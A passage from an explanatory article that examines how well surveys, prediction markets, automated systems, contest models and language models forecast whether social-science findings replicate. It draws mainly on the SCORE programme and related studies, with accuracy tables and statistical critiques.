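| Opening market price | 0.60 | 76% | 0.47 |
| Closing market price | 0.62 | 69% | 0.41 |
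| Survey average | 0.65 | 72% | 0.49 |
| Five top-ranked survey forecasters | 0.66 | 76% | 0.41 |
| Always "will replicate" | | 66% | |

Both sets of groups had an average forecast close to the true replication rate, but they were poor at telling which claims would replicate, and neither set's forecasts had a statistically significant correlation with the outcome. The other team's four correlations were higher, and all were significant. But those are rank correlations, unlike the groups', and with 29 claims the uncertainty is large. A correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.67, and one of 0.25 has an interval from about −0.13 to 0.56.

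Marcoci and colleagues conclude that both experienced participants and beginners had some ability to do better than chance. They base this partly on a measure equal to 1 minus the average absolute error, on which a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.50. After discussion, individual experienced participants scored 0.57 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.61) and beginners 0.58 (0.54 to 0.62). But giving every claim the base rate of 66% would have scored 0.55, which is inside both intervals, and giving every claim a 100% chance would have scored 0.66. The study therefore provides little evidence that the groups knew more than the base rate.

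The market's opening prices, which were based only on the original p-values, were right on 22 of the 29 claims, compared with 20 for the closing prices. A difference of two claims is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that trading improved them. This fits the earlier projects, in which a simple rule based on p-values was right as often as the markets.

After discussion, the experienced groups' accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, while the beginner groups' accuracy rose from 59% to 66%. Beginners also changed their estimates more, by about five percentage points, and became more confident. Among individuals, beginners ended up with a small but statistically significant lead in classification accuracy (p = 0.034). The lead was no longer significant (p = 0.064) when Marcoci and colleagues kept only the 24 replications that met a stricter standard for statistical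 power.

The experienced groups' forecasts largely agreed with the market's. Across all 100 claims, their correlation with closing prices was 0.68, compared with 0.35 for the beginners' forecasts. The experienced groups' forecasts matched the outcomes much less closely than they matched the market, so agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

Several things made these claims hard to forecast. Few people were experts on topics such as humour in Italy during lockdown, and behaviour changed as the pandemic went on, so a later study might find something different even if the original was sound. The organisers had also asked forecasters how likely a direct replication was to succeed, but 13 of the 29 replications used existing data. After discussion, the experienced groups were right on 72% of the replications with new data and 54% of those with existing data. Beginners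 did worse with new data (63%) than with existing data (69%), so the type of data doesn't clearly explain the poor results.

### Forecasts for whole fields

Before the first monthly round, in August 2019, the Replication Markets team asked people to forecast replication rates for SCORE as a whole and for each discipline. The overall forecast was 49% in the survey and 47% in the market. The observed rate was 49.3% by paper, or 55.1% by claim. Gordon and colleagues had suggested that people might be less optimistic when asked directly about a rate than when judging claims one at a time. The result fits that idea, though forecasters may have just repeated the rate of about half found in earlier projects.

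The forecasts for individual disciplines were less accurate. The two studies group disciplines in nearly the same way, and the observed rates come from Tyner and colleagues.

| Discipline | Survey forecast | Market forecast | Observed rate | Papers replicated or attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 57% | 42.5% | 10.2 of 24 |
| Political science | 49% | 45% | 52.0% | 7.8 of 15 |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 44% | 51.1% | 9.2 of 18 |
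| Business | 43% | 40% | 47.2% | 17.0 of 36 |
| Psychology | 42% | 41% | 49.0% | 28.4 of 58 |
| Education | 42% | 39% | 63.1% | 8.2 of 13 |

Forecasters expected economics to have the highest replication rate, but its observed rate was the lowest of any discipline. Education had the highest observed rate, although forecasters had expected it to do as badly as psychology. The survey forecasts were off by an average of 9.5 percentage points, whereas forecasting 49% for every discipline would have been off by an average of 4.6.

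The observed differences between disciplines were not statistically significant, so these misses don't prove that the forecasters were wrong about the disciplines. Abatayo and colleagues give 95% intervals of 28% to 64% for economics and 32% to 86% for education, and both survey forecasts fall inside them. Still, the results don't support the widespread expectation that economics would replicate more often than psychology. People interested in economics were more optimistic about it than other participants were, and the team did not find this pattern for any other discipline.

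Participants also thought newer papers were more likely to replicate. Their average forecast rose from 43% for papers from 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those from 2017 and 2018. Tyner and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of publication year on replication (p = 0.14).

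## How accurate were the machine scores?

SCORE's three automated systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not. Earlier, smaller studies had suggested that a statistical model could forecast replications about as well as a prediction market. Since SCORE ended, teams in a public contest have used its outcomes to help build better tools, though the tools' results are uneven.

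### Early promise

Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, collected 131 replications from psychology and economics. For each one, they recorded facts about the planned replication and the original study, such as the original's sample size, p-value, effect size and number of citations. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random subset of the variables.

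When trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest, the model was right about 70% of the time. Always predicting failure would have been right 57% of the time. The researchers had also used the test data to choose between algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's accuracy. For a stricter test, they registered predictions for the 21 *Science* and *Nature* replications before anyone carried them out. The model got 15 right (71%), with an AUC of 0.73. Always predicting success would have got 13 right, and the survey and market each got 18. With so few studies, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 86%.

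When the model and the market disagreed, the model often wrongly predicted failure. Only 43% of the replications in its training data had succeeded, compared with 62% in the new set, so it may have learned too low a base rate.

The model's most important predictors were the original study's statistical power, p-value and effect size. Another predictor was whether the finding was an interaction, meaning the effect of one variable depends on another. Of the 41 interactions, 8 replicated, compared with 48 of the other 90 findings.

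Other researchers tried to predict replication from a paper's wording. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. A critique, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, found duplicate papers in the training data. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can look more accurate than it is. The scores also correlated with language style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate.

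### How SCORE's systems worked

Synthetic Markets replaced human traders with software. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version. A program extracts 41 features from a paper, including p-values, sample size, citation counts, the authors' publication records and the journal's standing. Trading agents then receive these features and some cash. Each agent buys only one kind of contract, "will replicate" or "will not replicate", and buys when the paper's features fall within its own region of the feature space. The price starts at 0.50 and moves by the same kind of scoring rule as in the human markets, and the closing price is the paper's confidence score.

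The agents learn from papers whose replication results are known. After each round of trading, the program deletes agents that lost money. It copies the profitable ones with small random changes and mixes their settings. Over 50 generations this should leave agents whose trades push prices towards the right outcomes.

In a test on 192 papers from earlier replication projects, the system scored 68 papers and was 89% accurate on those. It gave no score to the other 124 because no agent had trained on a similar enough paper. If random guesses were used for those 124, overall accuracy would be about 64%.

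MACROSCORE and A+ took other approaches. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) lists the three systems' methods as synthetic markets, models built on interpretable features, reasoning over a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and software that breaks a text down into the structure of its argument.

### Why matching human scores was not enough

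The SCORE teams designed all three systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim, which was practical because thousands of claims had human scores and few had replication outcomes. Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) report that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't.

These two results are compatible. If we randomly shuffled the human scores among 100 claims, the scores would keep the same average and spread, but they would contain no information about which claims will replicate, and their expected AUC would be 0.5.

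A system that only partly reproduced the human ranking would predict outcomes much less well than the human scores did. The human scores had an estimated correlation with outcomes of about 0.45. If a machine's scores correlate at 0.3 with the human ones and add no information of their own, their expected correlation with outcomes is only 0.3 × 0.45, or about 0.14. This corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. Researchers would need more than 400 replications to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from random guessing (an AUC of 0.5), and SCORE completed far fewer. The machine scores may therefore have contained a little information, but too little for a test of this size to detect or to be of much use.

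The features may also have been weak. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues compared SCORE's repeatability measures with other possible signs of credibility and found a median absolute correlation of only 0.08. Many weak signs could together produce a useful forecast if they carried separate information, but a model first has to learn which ones matter. With 131 replications to learn from, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.09, so a true correlation of 0.08 is hard to distinguish from zero.

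### Three rounds of a public contest

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone with an automated method to predict replication outcomes. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Center for Open Science, 2025) describes the first round. Each team received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects as training data, then had to score 132 claims from SCORE whose outcomes were still unpublished. For each claim, teams got details of the article, the text of the result and, where available, an effect size and p-value.

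| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of scores | 4 points above bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of scores | | 33% | 29% |

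The table shows only each team's best submission, chosen after the outcomes were known. Teams could enter up to three sets of scores in the first round, so choosing the best one let them benefit somewhat from luck. Even so, none of the ten beat a constant forecast of 0.5. Claims replicated about half the time whatever score they received. All the teams beat random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but a forecaster with no knowledge can do the same by staying closer to 0.5.

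The models were much more accurate in the second round. The organisers' preprint, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. Always predicting success would have been right 52% of the time in the first round and 55% in the second, so the typical model went from showing no skill to beating that baseline by eight percentage points. According to the preprint, nearly all models beat 0.25, so the best-submission rule exaggerates the second-round result only slightly.

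The forecasts may have improved because the Center for Open Science had released the outcomes of the 132 first-round claims, which gave teams training data from the same programme as the new test. Earlier replication projects had concentrated on experiments in psychology and economics, while SCORE's claims came from many fields and often from observational data. The seven new teams can't fully explain the improvement, because the Center reports that all eight teams that took part in both rounds went from scoring worse than 0.25 to scoring better than 0.25. These teams also had more time and may have had better language models. The contest wasn't set up to separate these causes. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since teams had to submit by 7 January 2026 and SCORE's main results came out in April.

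The models also ranked the claims better, as measured by AUC. Teams could have lowered their Brier scores just by making less confident forecasts, but that would not have raised their AUC. If someone had used the second-round scores to choose which claims to check, starting with the lowest fifth, about 67% of those claims would have failed to replicate, compared with 45% of claims picked at random.

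The Center wants a practical tool to have a Brier score consistently below 0.20. If scores follow bell curves both for claims that replicate and for claims that don't, a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.66 has a Brier score of about 0.23. To reach 0.20, it would need an AUC of about 0.75, roughly what SCORE's human teams achieved on their 37 claims.

### What went wrong in the third round?

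In the third round, teams scored claims from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, which wasn't part of SCORE. Seven of the 15 teams were less accurate than a constant prediction of 0.5. The models still ranked the claims fairly well, but many of their high scores were too high. The Center for Open Science suggests this was due to a lower replication rate than in the earlier rounds, a different source of claims, and a small sample.

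The lower replication rate can only partly explain the teams' Brier scores. If otherwise well-calibrated forecasts are all ten percentage points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.10², or 0.01. That could raise a team's score from 0.245 to 0.255, but it can't account for the several scores the Center describes as relatively high.

Bad luck could account for some of the rest. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every claim either a 0.35 or a 0.65 chance of replicating has an expected Brier score of about 0.23. But it would score worse than 0.25 about 15% of the time on 41 claims, and about 3% of the time on 130. All the teams forecast the same claims, so an unlucky set would worsen many of their scores at once.

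The effect of the change of field is harder to assess, because the replication rate and the sample size changed at the same time and six of the 15 teams were new. A model tuned on SCORE's outcomes may have learned patterns that don't hold in health research, which would explain why high scores in particular were unreliable. The Center said in August 2026 that it would publish a fuller analysis in the autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems.

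The third-round result is probably the more relevant one for anyone who wants to use such a tool in a new field. The ranking may still be reasonably accurate there, but the probabilities will probably need adjusting once some replication outcomes from that field are known.

### Machines and people on the same claims

The median machine AUC of 0.66 isn't directly comparable with the human teams' 0.76, because the figures come from different tests and the human figure is very uncertain. The organisers' preprint makes a fairer comparison, reporting that the top second-round models were "in line with or ahead of" earlier efforts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison set. But these models were the best of many entries, and the typical entry predicted outcomes much less well.

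*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which people and software traded together. The study, run in April 2023, covered 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were not yet public. Every claim had a software-only market and a mixed market, and 15 also had a people-only market. Ninety-seven researchers took part. The software traders worked like those in Synthetic Markets and had trained on 402 replications, 89 of them from SCORE.

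The prices that Chakravorti and colleagues list for each claim give the following results.

| Market | Correct out of 30 | Brier score | Correct out of 15 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 17 | 0.249 | 8 | 0.262 |
| Mixed | 16 | 0.246 | 7 | 0.258 |
| People only | | | 9 | 0.244 |
| Base rate only | 17 | 0.246 | 8 | 0.249 |

None of the markets clearly beat the base rate. The software-only market priced all 30 claims between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that every claim would replicate, and its accuracy equalled the share that did. Its AUC was about 0.62 and the mixed market's was about 0.65, but with only 30 claims, neither differs reliably from chance (0.5).

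Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the other two kinds, but in their own psychology results the mixed market had a higher mean absolute error (0.523) than people alone (0.378). A group review on PREreview, a site for public comments on preprints, makes the same objection and adds that five claims per field are too few to rank the markets.

The comparison is sensitive to a single claim. The paper gives a human price of 0.23 for a sociology claim, which would predict failure, but lists it as a prediction of success. The table above uses 0.23. If that is a misprint for 0.77, people were right on ten of the 15 claims and their Brier score falls to 0.21.

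### Tests of language models

Large language models can also be used to forecast replications by simulating participants' answers. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) used four models to generate answers to 14 behavioural studies and checked whether the simulated data showed the original effect. Replications with human participants had succeeded for nine of the studies and failed for five.

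Mistral 7B, a small open model, had the highest F1 score, 77%, while GPT-4o scored 67%. F1 combines the share of a model's "replicable" labels that are correct with the share of replicable studies it identifies. If Saynova and colleagues calculated F1 for the replicable studies, labelling every study "replicable" would score 78%. The test therefore gives no sign of skill, though it was very small and used models that are now old.

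A model may also forecast a replication correctly because the published result was in its training data. SCORE's outcomes have been public since April 2026, so they are no longer a reliable test for models trained after that. The contest's first two rounds avoided this problem because teams submitted their scores before the outcomes were published.

Language models can also carry out part of the replication. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that can search the web and run code, on 39 SCORE claims. Of these, 20 had met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 had not. The agents had to extract the details of the original study, look for new data where suitable data existed online, plan and run the analysis, and judge the result. Agents built on four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 could design and run analyses but struggled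 to find new data. The researchers supplied the data for the analysis themselves so that a failed search would not affect the later stages.

Models do well when they can reanalyse the original data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers had a language model reanalyse 180 published studies. It produced a usable estimate for 169 and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. On a subset that people had also reanalysed, the model reached the original conclusion in 95% of studies, compared with 83% for people.

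A cheap reproducibility check would still be a weak predictor of whether a claim will replicate. Abatayo and colleagues found pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 among three measures of repeatability (replicability, reproducibility and robustness). They warn that the figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because claims were selected for robustness tests partly based on whether they had reproduced. But even if the highest figure, 0.30, is the correlation between reproducibility and replicability, a perfect reproducibility checker would predict replication less accurately than SCORE's human teams.

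Entrants in the Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026 with a pilot prize pool of $500,000, will forecast the effects measured in randomised trials whose results they have never seen. These trials are original studies rather than replications.
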